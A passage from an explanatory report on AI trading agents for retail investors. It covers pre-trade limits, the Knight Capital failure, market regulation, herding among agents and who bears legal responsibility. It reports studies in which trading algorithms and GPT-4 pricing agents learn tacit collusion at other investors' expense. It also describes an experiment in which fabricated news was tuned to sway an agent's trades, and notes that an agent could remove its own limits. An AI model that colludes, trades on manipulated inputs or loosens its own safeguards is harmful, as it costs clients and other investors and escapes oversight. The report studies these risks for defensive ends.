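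A limit on the order rate catches a faulty agent if it trades quickly, such as one that misreads "buy when the price falls 2%" and buys every minute. A stricter version switches the agent off after a set number of repeated trades, until a person switches it back on. Neither version catches an agent that makes one wrong purchase each morning.

The last check looks for duplicates, such as two orders for the same amount of the same share within a few seconds. It catches an order the agent resends because the broker's reply got lost. It may miss the repeat if the model recalculates the amount as $1,990 instead of $2,000. A strict version will sometimes reject a second purchase that the client wanted.

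The table shows how each control could change the $2,250 loss. The settings are illustrative.

| Control | Term it reduces | Example | Loss before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted assets | Loss per dollar traded | Only heavily traded funds, with a 0.1% loss | $225 |
| Order size | Order size | At most $200 | $900 |
| Price range | Loss per dollar traded | Loss falls to 0.5% | $1,125 |
| Total exposure | Total amount traded, if the agent only buys | At most $10,000 | $100 |
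| Order rate | Orders per minute | At most 2 | $450 |
| Duplicates | Orders per minute | Half the orders are repeats | $1,125 |
| Live monitoring and a kill switch | Minutes until someone acts | 5 minutes | $250 |

The size limit reduces the loss only if the agent doesn't compensate by placing more orders. If it places 25 orders of $200 each per minute, the loss is $2,250 again.

Trades that no careful adviser would recommend can pass all six pre-trade checks. Suppose the client has $30,000 in cash for a house deposit, and the agent puts $500 of it into a broad share fund every trading day. Each order is small, fairly priced and for a permitted fund. After 60 trading days, the whole deposit is in shares, and a 20% fall would cost the client $6,000. A limit on total share holdings would help only if someone had set it with the deposit in mind.

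### Watching the agent and stopping it

Live monitoring can catch patterns that individual orders don't reveal, such as mounting losses or a burst of rejected orders. It can also compare the agent's record of its holdings with the broker's. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, requires alerts within five seconds of an event. In the example, the agent sends less than one order in that time. People would spend nearly all of the 45 minutes noticing the alert, understanding it and acting.

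The regulation requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor trading. A customer who gets phone notifications usually has no one else watching. Monitoring can also miss faults that look like normal trading, such as the daily $500 purchases, and it can miss trades that should have happened but didn't, such as Betterment's missing tax sales.

A kill switch lets a firm stop a trading system quickly once someone has decided to do so. The European Commission's regulation requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue, and to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders or any subset of them, though this doesn't require one physical button.

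If the firm cancels the waiting orders while the agent can still trade, the agent may treat the task as unfinished and send them again. It is safer to block new orders first, then cancel the waiting ones and confirm that the cancellations went through. Robinhood's customers may likewise have to check for open orders after they disconnect an agent.

Cancelling every open order can leave the client worse off. Suppose the agent has bought $10,000 of a volatile share and placed an order to sell it if the price falls 5%. If the kill switch cancels that order, a 20% fall costs the client $2,000 instead of about $500. The person stopping the agent needs to know which orders protect existing holdings, and someone must decide what to do with those holdings afterwards.

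An automatic trigger saves the time a person would spend deciding. In the original example, the agent loses $50 a minute, so a broker that pauses it after a $200 loss would stop it in four minutes. The threshold is hard to choose, because a $10,000 share portfolio that falls 2% on an ordinary day also loses $200.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had limits and warnings, but they weren't connected to the system that sent its orders. The failure involved conventional software, not AI. Knight's order router took customers' orders, split them where necessary, and sent them to exchanges.

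According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's router still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight meant to delete. But a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't have a second technician check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

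The first warnings came at about 8:01 on the morning of the launch. Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

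Knight had a price limit, but it did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing linked that limit to the router. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedures for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

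Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of short positions, and it lost more than $460 million. On average, the unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute and lost about 7 cents per dollar. At that pace, a working $2 million limit would have stopped the router in about one second, and a person who stopped it after five minutes would have kept the loss to about $51 million.

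Many of the failed controls would have been easy to fix. The SEC found that a second check of the servers could have prevented the incident. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not check whether its systems could send other wrong orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

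### What carries over to AI agents

The same mistakes are possible with an AI agent. A provider may update the model, or a broker may change one of its tools, without anyone retesting a standing instruction that the customer wrote months ago. A limit may appear on a settings page without blocking orders that exceed it. The first attempted fix may make things worse, so it is better to stop the agent before looking for the cause.

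An agent that consults a language model before each order may take several seconds per order, whereas Knight's router made about 89,000 trades a minute. That delay disappears if the agent writes a trading program and leaves it running. Knight's fault was also repeatable, which a language model's may not be, so Knight's engineers could in principle have found it by comparing the eighth server with the others.

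Another difference is how easily ordinary code can recognise a fault. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. That would have revealed the problem almost immediately, because the router was trading far more shares than customers had ordered. An agent's orders are much easier to check against a 60/40 target with a 5-point threshold than against an instruction to "look for opportunities", which doesn't specify a share or an amount.

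### What the trading rules require

The American market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force when Knight failed. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to control the risks of the orders they send. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that the rule applies whether a person or a computer enters the order. If any electronic system is involved in executing the order, the pre-trade controls must be automatic, so a broker can't replace them with human approval.

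The EU regulation on algorithmic trading, often called RTS 6, is more specific about the controls. Britain has kept its own version since leaving the EU. The American column in the table follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011).

| | US market access rule | EU and UK rules |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Block securities that the customer may not trade | Block instruments that the trader may not trade |
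| Size and price | Reject orders outside appropriate limits | Set price ranges and maximum order values and volumes |
| Total exposure | Set credit or capital limits for each customer and the broker | Set market and credit risk limits |
| Order rate | Apply size and price limits to single orders or over a short period | Limit messages and switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated trades |
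| Duplicates | Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Not listed separately |
| Monitoring | Send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Kill switch | Not listed separately | Required |
| Review | Review every year, with certification by the chief executive | Carry out a self-assessment every year |

Both systems let the firm choose most of the numbers. This flexibility is sensible because an order of normal size for a pension fund would be far too large for an individual saver, but it also lets a firm set a limit so high that it never stops anything. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, which regulates American brokers, found firms with unreasonable credit and capital thresholds.

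The FCA's most recent review of British firms, *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), found that all ten trading firms had adequate pre-trade controls. The weaknesses were mainly organisational. Some firms had not made clear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff didn't understand them well. Firms that used outside suppliers' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulation tests, and some did not understand well how those algorithms had been developed. A firm that buys access to a language model could easily have the same problem.

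The FCA required two of the ten firms it reviewed to give formal assurances of improvement, called attestations (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). All ten were principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, so the results are weak evidence about brokers that serve ordinary savers.

The 2026 developments in Europe are guidance and proposals, not new rules for agents. In February, ESMA clarified that human approval does not exempt a firm from the algorithmic trading rules. If a program chooses the timing, price or quantity of an order, the trade is algorithmic even if a trader approves it. A professional system at the "Act with approval" level can therefore need the same checks as one that acts autonomously.

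The briefing also asks firms to consider the risks of trading signals from generative AI when they set their checks. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. For now, the EU's AI Act does not treat AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so the Act's human-oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply.

In Britain, the FCA has proposed moving some rules for trading venues into its Handbook and revoking others, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. The changes listed there don't include RTS 6.

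In the United States, FINRA's 2026 oversight report has a new section on generative AI. According to Sidley's summary, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA advises that autonomous agents may require new oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems.

### Whether the rules protect a customer with an agent

These rules give a customer some protection from an agent's obvious malfunctions, such as an order at an absurd price, a duplicate order or a purchase that exceeds the customer's credit limit. They offer almost no protection from the 60 daily purchases that put the client's house deposit into shares.

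The American rule requires controls that limit the broker's financial exposure. When a client buys a fund with their own cash, the broker has little at risk, whatever the cash was for. The SEC staff's answers also mention protecting other market participants and the financial system, but a saver who invests $500 a day doesn't threaten either. The rule also requires controls to ensure compliance with other regulations, but a purchase can comply with all the rules for entering an order and still be wrong for the client.

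Protection may be weaker still if the customer's broker sends its orders through another firm. According to the SEC staff, the market access rule then applies only to the firm with direct access to the exchange. That firm must set a credit limit for the broker, not for each of the broker's customers. A limit large enough for all of a broker's orders is very unlikely to stop one customer's agent.

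European rules might apply more broadly. ESMA says that when another market participant's algorithm initiates an order, the firm that executes it counts as trading by algorithm and is responsible for the controls. A firm that gives a client direct electronic access to a market is also responsible for that client's compliance, even if the client is not a regulated firm. But ESMA's briefing is about professional trading, and it's unclear whether either case covers a saver who connects a chatbot to an ordinary brokerage account. Even if one did, the required checks would allow a $500 purchase each morning.

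American lawmakers have questioned the SEC about the safety of agentic trading since Robinhood's launch, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). In *AI's Next Flash Crash?* (2026), Dempster, an executive at the broker TradeStation, argues that brokers should update their controls before a market event forces them to.

Limits based on personal circumstances would be the most useful change for this client. The broker could keep $30,000 in cash until spring, cap the amount the agent trades each month, and end the agent's authority on a set date unless the client renews it. The broker would have to enforce these limits itself, because an agent that can change its own settings could remove them.

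Customers may also loosen their limits over time. CFA Institute warns that firms may widen limits to reduce overrides and never tighten them again. It cites the investment firm Two Sigma, which settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025 after a researcher changed live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years.

A customer whose agent keeps reaching a $200 order limit may raise it to $500 and later to $2,000. If nothing else changes, the agent could then lose ten times as much before someone stops it. A broker could make customers wait a day before a higher limit takes effect, but apply a lower one immediately.

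## What happens when many accounts follow similar models

A $100 purchase by one customer's agent has no visible effect on the price of a large company's shares. If 200,000 agents make the same purchase in the same minute, their orders total $20 million, and each order can still pass its broker's pre-trade checks. Limits on each account therefore can't control the risk that the combined orders will move the price, which depends on how often agents place the same order at the same time.

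### Why similar orders don't cancel out

Suppose each account places one $100 order and is equally likely to buy or sell. If the accounts decide independently, most purchases offset sales, and only a small imbalance reaches the rest of the market. The variance of the average order shows how large the imbalance tends to be:

variance of the average order = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Here σ² is the variance of one account's order, N is the number of accounts, and ρ is the correlation between any two accounts' orders. The correlation is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

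The variance of the total orders from N accounts is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², which measure how far each account moves with each of the others. Dividing the total by N to get the average divides the variance by N², and rearranging gives the formula.

As N grows, the term containing (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance never falls below 30% of that of a single order, however many accounts there are. If orders are equal in size, this correlation means two accounts trade in the same direction 65% of the time, compared with 50% with no correlation.

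The table shows the typical gap between purchases and sales, measured as one standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

| Accounts | No correlation | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | $1,400 | $5,500 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $548,000 |
| 200,000 | $45,000 | $2 million | $11 million |

The last row is roughly the number of Robinhood customers with an account for agents. An imbalance of $11 million is tiny in a market where hundreds of billions of dollars of shares change hands each day, but it would be 11 times the normal daily trading in a small company whose shares trade $1 million a day. Any trouble from customers' agents would therefore probably appear first in the shares of small companies or in obscure cryptocurrencies.

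The formula uses a fixed correlation, although the correlation may rise in a crisis. It also leaves out whether the orders push prices further in the direction they are already moving. Similar orders are most dangerous when they do, because many accounts are then selling as prices fall or buying as they rise. Accounts that all rebalance to 60/40 also place almost identical orders, but they buy shares after a fall, which supports the price.

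*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. When many agents depend on one underlying AI model, adding more agents cannot reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain floor. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve system, chose illustrative numbers, so their paper explains why a floor would exist but doesn't estimate how high it would be.

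### How orders become alike

Accounts at different brokers may run on the same model and so share its preferences and mistakes. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 survey of trading agents, describes research in which most models preferred technology companies and large companies. Shared mistakes matter because a market of naive traders can produce sensible prices only if their errors are independent, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). A provider could also change the behaviour of thousands of accounts overnight by updating its model.

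Human approval reduces the imbalance only to the extent that clients reject orders. If each client independently approves a fraction p of the orders, the imbalance among many accounts falls to about p times its original size. The French savers who rebalanced after 48% of alerts would cut an $11 million imbalance to about $5.3 million. Clients who approve 99.8% of orders would leave it almost unchanged.

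Requiring clients to approve trades also spreads orders out, because people answer at different times. If 10,000 agents each sell $1,000 of a share in the same minute, the market receives $10 million of sell orders in that minute. If clients approve the sales at random moments over a 390-minute trading day, the market receives about $26,000 a minute on average, and other investors have time to notice the falling price and buy. This delay may benefit the market as a whole more than the clients' judgement does.

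Shared data can make even different models act alike. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues review, researchers wrote fake financial news and refined it according to an agent's reactions. 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and 26.7% changed the trade. In another experiment, models largely copied the analyst rating in the report they were reading, even when it was fake. A client who has to approve the trade might check the story, and the delay gives the company in the story time to deny it, but approval achieves little if the client has read the same false story elsewhere.

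Similar instructions have the same effect. Thousands of customers may copy a broker's sample prompt, such as Robinhood's instruction to buy a share after a 2% fall. Those purchases would tend to slow a fall, while stop-losses would tend to deepen it because they sell after the price has dropped. Automatic exits improved the average result in Barton and colleagues' test, but those trades used simulated money and could not move the price. If thousands of real accounts had stops set at a 2% fall, their sales might deepen the fall to 3% and trigger another group's stops.

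Requiring approval for each stop-loss would interrupt that sequence, but it would also leave the client exposed to further losses while the request is pending. Clients therefore have a good reason to exempt stop-losses from approval, even though these orders are among the most likely to amplify a fall.

Finally, agents can react to each other's trades. One sells, the price drops, and another sells because of the drop. This can happen even if the agents don't share a model, data or instructions. Nagaraj and Lee add that if agents defer to each other more under stress, their behaviour becomes correlated even without a common shock.

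Requiring people to approve trades slows this chain from seconds to minutes or hours, but people also panic together. The French savers approved fewer rebalancing trades when markets were falling, so the approval step held back purchases that would have supported prices while many other investors were selling.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated trading produced this kind of feedback long before language models. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices were already falling, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. According to a report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the group's algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

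High-speed traders bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, about 9% below the previous day's close, before recovering most of that loss within minutes.

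The algorithm followed its instructions exactly. Those instructions used trading volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb, which failed when traders kept reselling the same contracts to one another. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall this one sale caused.

Human caution also contributed, because many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved sharply so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together they removed buyers from the market. A five-second halt in the futures market worked better because it stopped everyone at once, and prices began to recover soon after. A single firm's kill switch can't do this because other firms' algorithms keep trading.

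### Whether language models follow the crowd

Some experiments suggest that language models are less prone to herding than people. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) used language models to repeat an experiment originally run on 32 financial professionals. Participants take turns trading an asset that may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each gets a private, imperfect clue about its value and can see what earlier participants did. Herding means ignoring the clue to follow the trend.

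Across different versions of the experiment, four language models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. The models based 0–9% of their decisions on other people's trades instead, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models ignored their private information, they usually traded against the trend.

The models sometimes relied too heavily on their own information and gave too little weight to the useful information that other people's trades can contain. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making the most profitable decision, the models followed others when that was profitable, though still reluctantly. A trading firm would probably give its agents similar guidance, so the original result may understate how much they would herd in practice.

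A larger problem with applying these results to a real market is that the experiment gives participants different clues, whereas agents in a market may use the same model to read the same news. If 10,000 agents all decide from one headline that a company is in trouble, their orders will be almost perfectly correlated, even though none has copied another and so none has herded in Hansen and Lee's sense. Hansen and Lee deliberately left this risk to other research. The models they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, are also old.

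Two other studies suggest that models vary less than people do. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), simulated traders kept prices close to the asset's underlying value and formed weaker bubbles than people did, but the simulated traders' final results were more alike than people's. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) also found less variety among models than among people. Weaker bubbles would make markets safer, but less variety could leave fewer traders willing to take the other side when the models are wrong.

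Newer models have produced large bubbles. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, placed six agents in a simulated market for 50 periods. The agents only forecast prices, and their forecasts determined the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and 1.05 reflects a 5% interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's underlying value. If everyone forecasts 105, the price is about 103, so an optimistic forecast almost comes true.

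Saxena and colleagues first filled each market with copies of one model. Of the 15 models, five formed bubbles, with prices staying above 300 for at least three periods. Three kept the price at or very near 60, and the other seven formed no bubbles but made systematic errors. People had formed bubbles in five of the six markets in the original experiment.

The researchers then put six different models in the same market. Only two of them formed bubbles on their own, yet the mixed market formed bubbles in about half of 50 runs, some after a long calm period.

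The mixture was unstable partly because capable models adapted. On its own, Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60. When placed with five copies of Qwen3-14B, which tended to chase rising prices, it began to predict their forecasts and follow the trend. It averaged 536 points a period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and made the price swings sharper. GPT-5 Mini also started following the trend, but it dampened the swings and earned only 320 points.

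This complicates Nagaraj and Lee's recommendation to limit how far the financial system depends on any one model. Using several models should stop one faulty update from affecting everyone, but it doesn't stop agents from responding to each other. The simulated market is too simple to predict how often real bubbles would form, since it has only six participants, no outside news, and a price that depends directly on their forecasts. It does show that how a model behaves on its own is a poor guide to how it behaves in a group.

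### How algorithms can profit by holding back

Traders can also act alike in ways that make them money at other investors' expense. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and each unit they buy raises the price by $1. If both buy four units, the price rises by $8 and each earns 4 × $4, or $16. If both buy three, it rises by only $6 and each earns 3 × $6, or $18. But if one buys four while the other buys three, the first earns $20 and the second $15, so each is tempted to buy more. Competition normally brings the price closer to the share's real value.

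Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simulated algorithms can learn to hold back without communicating. These were not language models. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest rewards. The particular method, Q-learning, keeps a score for each action in each situation:

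new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + discounted value of the best next action)

The forgetting rate, α, determines how much the latest result counts. At first, the program often tries actions at random, but over time it increasingly chooses the one with the highest score.

The algorithms reached profits above the competitive level in two ways. The first occurred when there was little random trading and many investors did not respond to new information, which made last period's price a good indicator of how aggressively the other algorithms had traded. The algorithms learned to trade cautiously while the price stayed near its usual level and aggressively after it moved far away. An algorithm that bought too much would gain once, then lose profits in the aggressive trading that followed.

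When prices were too noisy for this to work, the algorithms traded cautiously because of a learning error. Suppose an aggressive trade earns $10 on average and has a score of 10, while a cautious one has a score of 5. If the aggressive trade loses $50 and α is 0.5, its score drops to −20 (ignoring future profits). The algorithm switches to the cautious trade and may never try the aggressive one often enough to correct the mistake. If the aggressive trade gains $70 instead, its score rises to 40, but the algorithm keeps repeating it and the score drifts back towards 10. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and the algorithms gradually stop making aggressive trades. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

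The extra profit comes from other investors' losses. In one low-noise simulation, two algorithms earned about 54 units each per period, and the investors who did not respond to information lost about 108. Dou and colleagues suggest these investors could represent ordinary people who trade on price patterns. Prices also contained less information about what the asset was worth.

The result is hard to apply to real markets. The simulations had only two to nine informed traders, all with the same algorithm and settings. They took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period a minute during American trading hours, even 20 million periods would take about 200 years. Firms could train their algorithms much faster in a simulation, but what the algorithms learned there might not work against real competitors.

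Adding more traders does not always reduce collusion. With little noise, collusion weakened once there were more than a few traders. With a lot of noise, the traders' profits above the competitive level grew relative to a perfect cartel's as the number of traders increased.

Later research questions whether the apparent punishments deter anyone. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tested Q-learning programs that set product prices. The programs retaliated against any unexpected price, including a cooperative increase, and they undercut opponents even when those opponents punished undercutting. The results suggest that behaviour resembling a threat may be a by-product of learning, although the study did not cover securities trading. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using the word "collusion" when there is no agreement or intent.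 His objection matters for the law, but it does not change how much investors would lose.

Most of the evidence that language models collude comes from simulated product markets. Ren and colleagues report that GPT-4 pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that sellers in a simulated auction colluded much more when they could exchange messages. Having a person approve each trade would do little to prevent collusion in securities markets, because each order would look only slightly cautious. Detecting it requires comparing many traders' orders over time.

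### What authorities have observed and what they fear

Authorities have seen AI use grow but, as in the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, have found few agents with broad autonomy. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption and lacked good data. These findings do not show whether AI has made markets less stable.

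Official warnings about herding concern the future. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2025 that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, amplifying shocks. The Financial Stability Board had included correlated markets among the main risks in a 2024 report. The International Monetary Fund found in its main assessment, also from 2024, that herding was among the risks people most often cited in connection with generative AI in capital markets, which is evidence that people are concerned about herding, not that it is happening.

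Mills fears that shared models, data and suppliers could cause correlated behaviour and common points of failure. He also describes a risk outside trading, though only as a theoretical possibility, in which agents continually move customers' money to wherever it earns most. British savers have about £300 billion in low-interest accounts. If agents moved 1% of it in a day, £3 billion would leave the banks that hold it. The savers would earn more interest, but a bank that relied on those deposits might struggle to replace them.

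Mills recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to monitor behaviour across firms and detect such patterns. Researchers can already measure herding from trading records, but Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied these methods to AI agents in live markets. One broker's records would not be enough, because agents using the same model may trade through many brokers. If every order were labelled with the model behind it, regulators could estimate ρ directly and check whether it rises when prices fall.

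## Who is responsible for the advice and the trade

If an agent loses money that a client had saved for a house, responsibility for the loss falls on a firm, a manager or the client, not on the software. Mills notes that, according to the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue one.

Who is responsible for a trade depends mainly on whether a firm recommended it and who had the authority to make it. Both are affected by the agent's level of autonomy and by who owns the agent. An advice firm that lets its own system trade for a client has far greater duties to that client than a broker that carries out orders from an agent the client has connected.

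### What a firm owes the client at each level

American law treats investment advisers and brokers differently. The Investment Advisers Act covers anyone in the business of giving advice on securities for compensation. The provider of an AI tool that generates such advice could fall under the Act, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). An adviser has a fiduciary duty to serve the client's best interest for as long as the relationship lasts. A broker mainly carries out orders, but when it recommends a trade to an ordinary investor, Regulation Best Interest requires it to act in the investor's best interest, take care over the recommendation and deal with its conflicts of interest.

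British rules mainly distinguish between guidance and regulated advice. Guidance provides information or narrows down the options. Regulated advice recommends something to a person based on their circumstances, and a firm needs the FCA's authorisation to give it. A newer category, targeted support, lets firms make recommendations to groups of customers with common characteristics. The Consumer Duty also requires authorised firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. British rules on suitability and on carrying out orders grew out of the EU's and are still close to them.

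The table assumes that an authorised firm provides the system.

| Level | What the client receives | Main duty in the US | Main duty in the UK, besides the Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Information | Communicate fairly, without misleading the client | The same |
| Recommend | Advice on a specific investment | Fiduciary duty for an adviser, Regulation Best Interest for a broker | Recommend only what is suitable |
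| Act with approval | An order carried out, often after advice | Seek the best terms reasonably available, and meet the advice duties if the firm recommended the trade | The same, with a check that the client understands a complex product if the firm gave no advice |
| Act autonomously | Discretionary management | Fiduciary duty over the whole account, including monitoring it | Keep the portfolio suitable |

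The legal categories don't match the four levels exactly, because they are based on the dealings between the firm and the client, whereas the levels describe the interaction between a person and a machine. For example, if an adviser with a discretionary mandate approves each of the system's trades, the system is at the "Act with approval" level, but the client is receiving discretionary management.

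Suppose an advice firm's system overlooks the house deposit, and the client loses $3,600 of it when share prices fall. If the software only left the deposit out of a summary, the adviser who relied on the summary is still responsible for the advice. If the software proposed the 60/40 portfolio, the firm has to show that it had good reason to think the portfolio suited this client, which is hard to do when its own notes mention the deposit. The client's approval doesn't excuse an unsuitable recommendation, and it is weak evidence that the client really checked it. If the system traded under a mandate, the firm can't defend itself by showing that every trade kept to the 60/40 target, because the target itself was wrong for the client.

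Suppose the client had instead connected a general-purpose chatbot to a brokerage account, and the chatbot had made the same mistake. The broker carried out an order, and the chatbot's developer may not count as an adviser, so perhaps no firm involved had a duty to ask what the money was for.

### Whether a person has to be involved

Most of these duties apply to a firm whether or not a person looked at the trade. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only of high-risk systems, which in finance are those that judge people's creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Investment advice and trading are not on the list. Under the EU's investment rules, a firm that automates its advice or portfolio management is still fully responsible for judging suitability.

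Hong Kong comes closer to requiring a person, at least for advice. In a November 2024 circular, its Securities and Futures Commission classed investment advice from language models as a high-risk use and told licensed firms to have a person check the output for factual accuracy before passing it to the client. That check should catch a nonexistent savings account, but it could easily miss the house deposit.

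### The case for and against Robinhood's position

Robinhood states that customers assume all risk for the orders their AI agents place, and that it is not responsible for losses from the agents' decisions. Customers are also responsible for checking that their agents are working as they intended. Robinhood says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". The word "recommend" matters most in law, because Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation.

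There is a good case for this position. Brokers have long carried out customers' own orders without judging whether the orders are wise, which is one reason trading is now so cheap. A customer who connects an agent has chosen the model, written the instruction and decided how much money to put at risk. Robinhood can't see the whole conversation between the customer and an outside agent, so it may not know, for example, that the customer is about to buy a house. If it had to judge the suitability of every order an agent sent, it would have to question customers as an adviser does and charge them for it, or stop accepting agents. Customers might then give their passwords to software with fewer safeguards.

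The counterargument is that Robinhood does more than receive orders. It built the tools that agents use, suggests instructions to customers, sells data for agents and decides which safeguards to offer. It is also the only party that can reliably block a bad order. An ordinary customer may reasonably expect a registered broker to provide more protection than a page of warnings.

If Regulation Best Interest applies to an agent's trade, Robinhood also can't remove its duty by warning customers and having them accept the risk, because section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act. The duty exists only if something the broker does amounts to a recommendation, so the dispute depends on that question. Regulators decide it from the circumstances, including whether a message could reasonably be taken as a call to trade and how closely it is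 tailored to the customer.

By that test, Robinhood's position is strongest when a customer tells an outside agent to buy $100 of a named share after a 2% fall, because the customer has chosen the share, the amount and the condition. Its position is weaker when a customer asks one of its in-app agents to look for opportunities, because software Robinhood offers then reads the customer's portfolio and picks the share. Robinhood's warnings describe the product as a way to connect a third-party agent. That description fits the service it launched in May better than the in-app agents it now advertises as ready to scan the market, review a portfolio and trade. Another company may still supply the model in those agents, but the customer gets the agent from Robinhood.

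A statement by SEC staff in April 2026 suggests something similar, although it covers only screens for trading cryptocurrency. Alston & Bird's *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026) explains that a provider may not count as a broker if users control the details of each transaction, even if it charges a fee each time. But McDermott's *SEC broker-dealer registration for crypto interfaces* explains that a provider that tells users one trading route has the "best price" may have built discretion into its software, which brings it closer to being a broker. An agent that chooses investments exercises far more discretion than a screen that ranks routes. This reasoning matters more for AI developers than for Robinhood, which is already a registered broker.

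The Advisers Act exempts publishers of impersonal advice, such as financial newspapers, and a developer could argue that its general tool is similar. The comparison is reasonable for a chatbot that explains what a bond is, but much weaker for one that has read a customer's holdings and is about to sell some of them.

### The 13 questions to the SEC

Seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives raised these issues in a letter to SEC chairman Paul Atkins on 23 June 2026 (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026). They mainly asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any of its duties, including supervision, record-keeping and compliance with Regulation Best Interest.

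The lawmakers also asked what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade, when developers would have to register as brokers or advisers, whether they must act in the user's best interest, and what rules govern their use of customers' financial data.

The lawmakers also asked whether the SEC had consulted the brokers and AI companies or formally approved the launch of agentic trading, and whether it required safeguards such as funding limits, trade approvals and logs. They asked what it had done to assess herding, prompt injection and models' ability to comply with securities law. Finally, they asked whether the SEC has enough power to deal with the risks or needs new legislation.

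The lawmakers requested written answers by 31 July and encouraged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it withdrew in June 2025. The SEC does not appear to have published any answers, or adopted rules specifically for customers' agents, by early December.

Until it is clear who is responsible for an AI system's advice and trades, brokers and customers have to guess how existing law applies. Court rulings may not settle this soon, because American brokers' contracts usually require customers to take disputes to arbitration, and one arbitrator's decision doesn't bind another. Robinhood customers with similar losses could therefore get different results.

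### FINRA's list of agent risks

FINRA has given brokers more practical guidance but has left the main legal question open. Its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) lists seven kinds of risk from agents. The examples in the table are illustrative.

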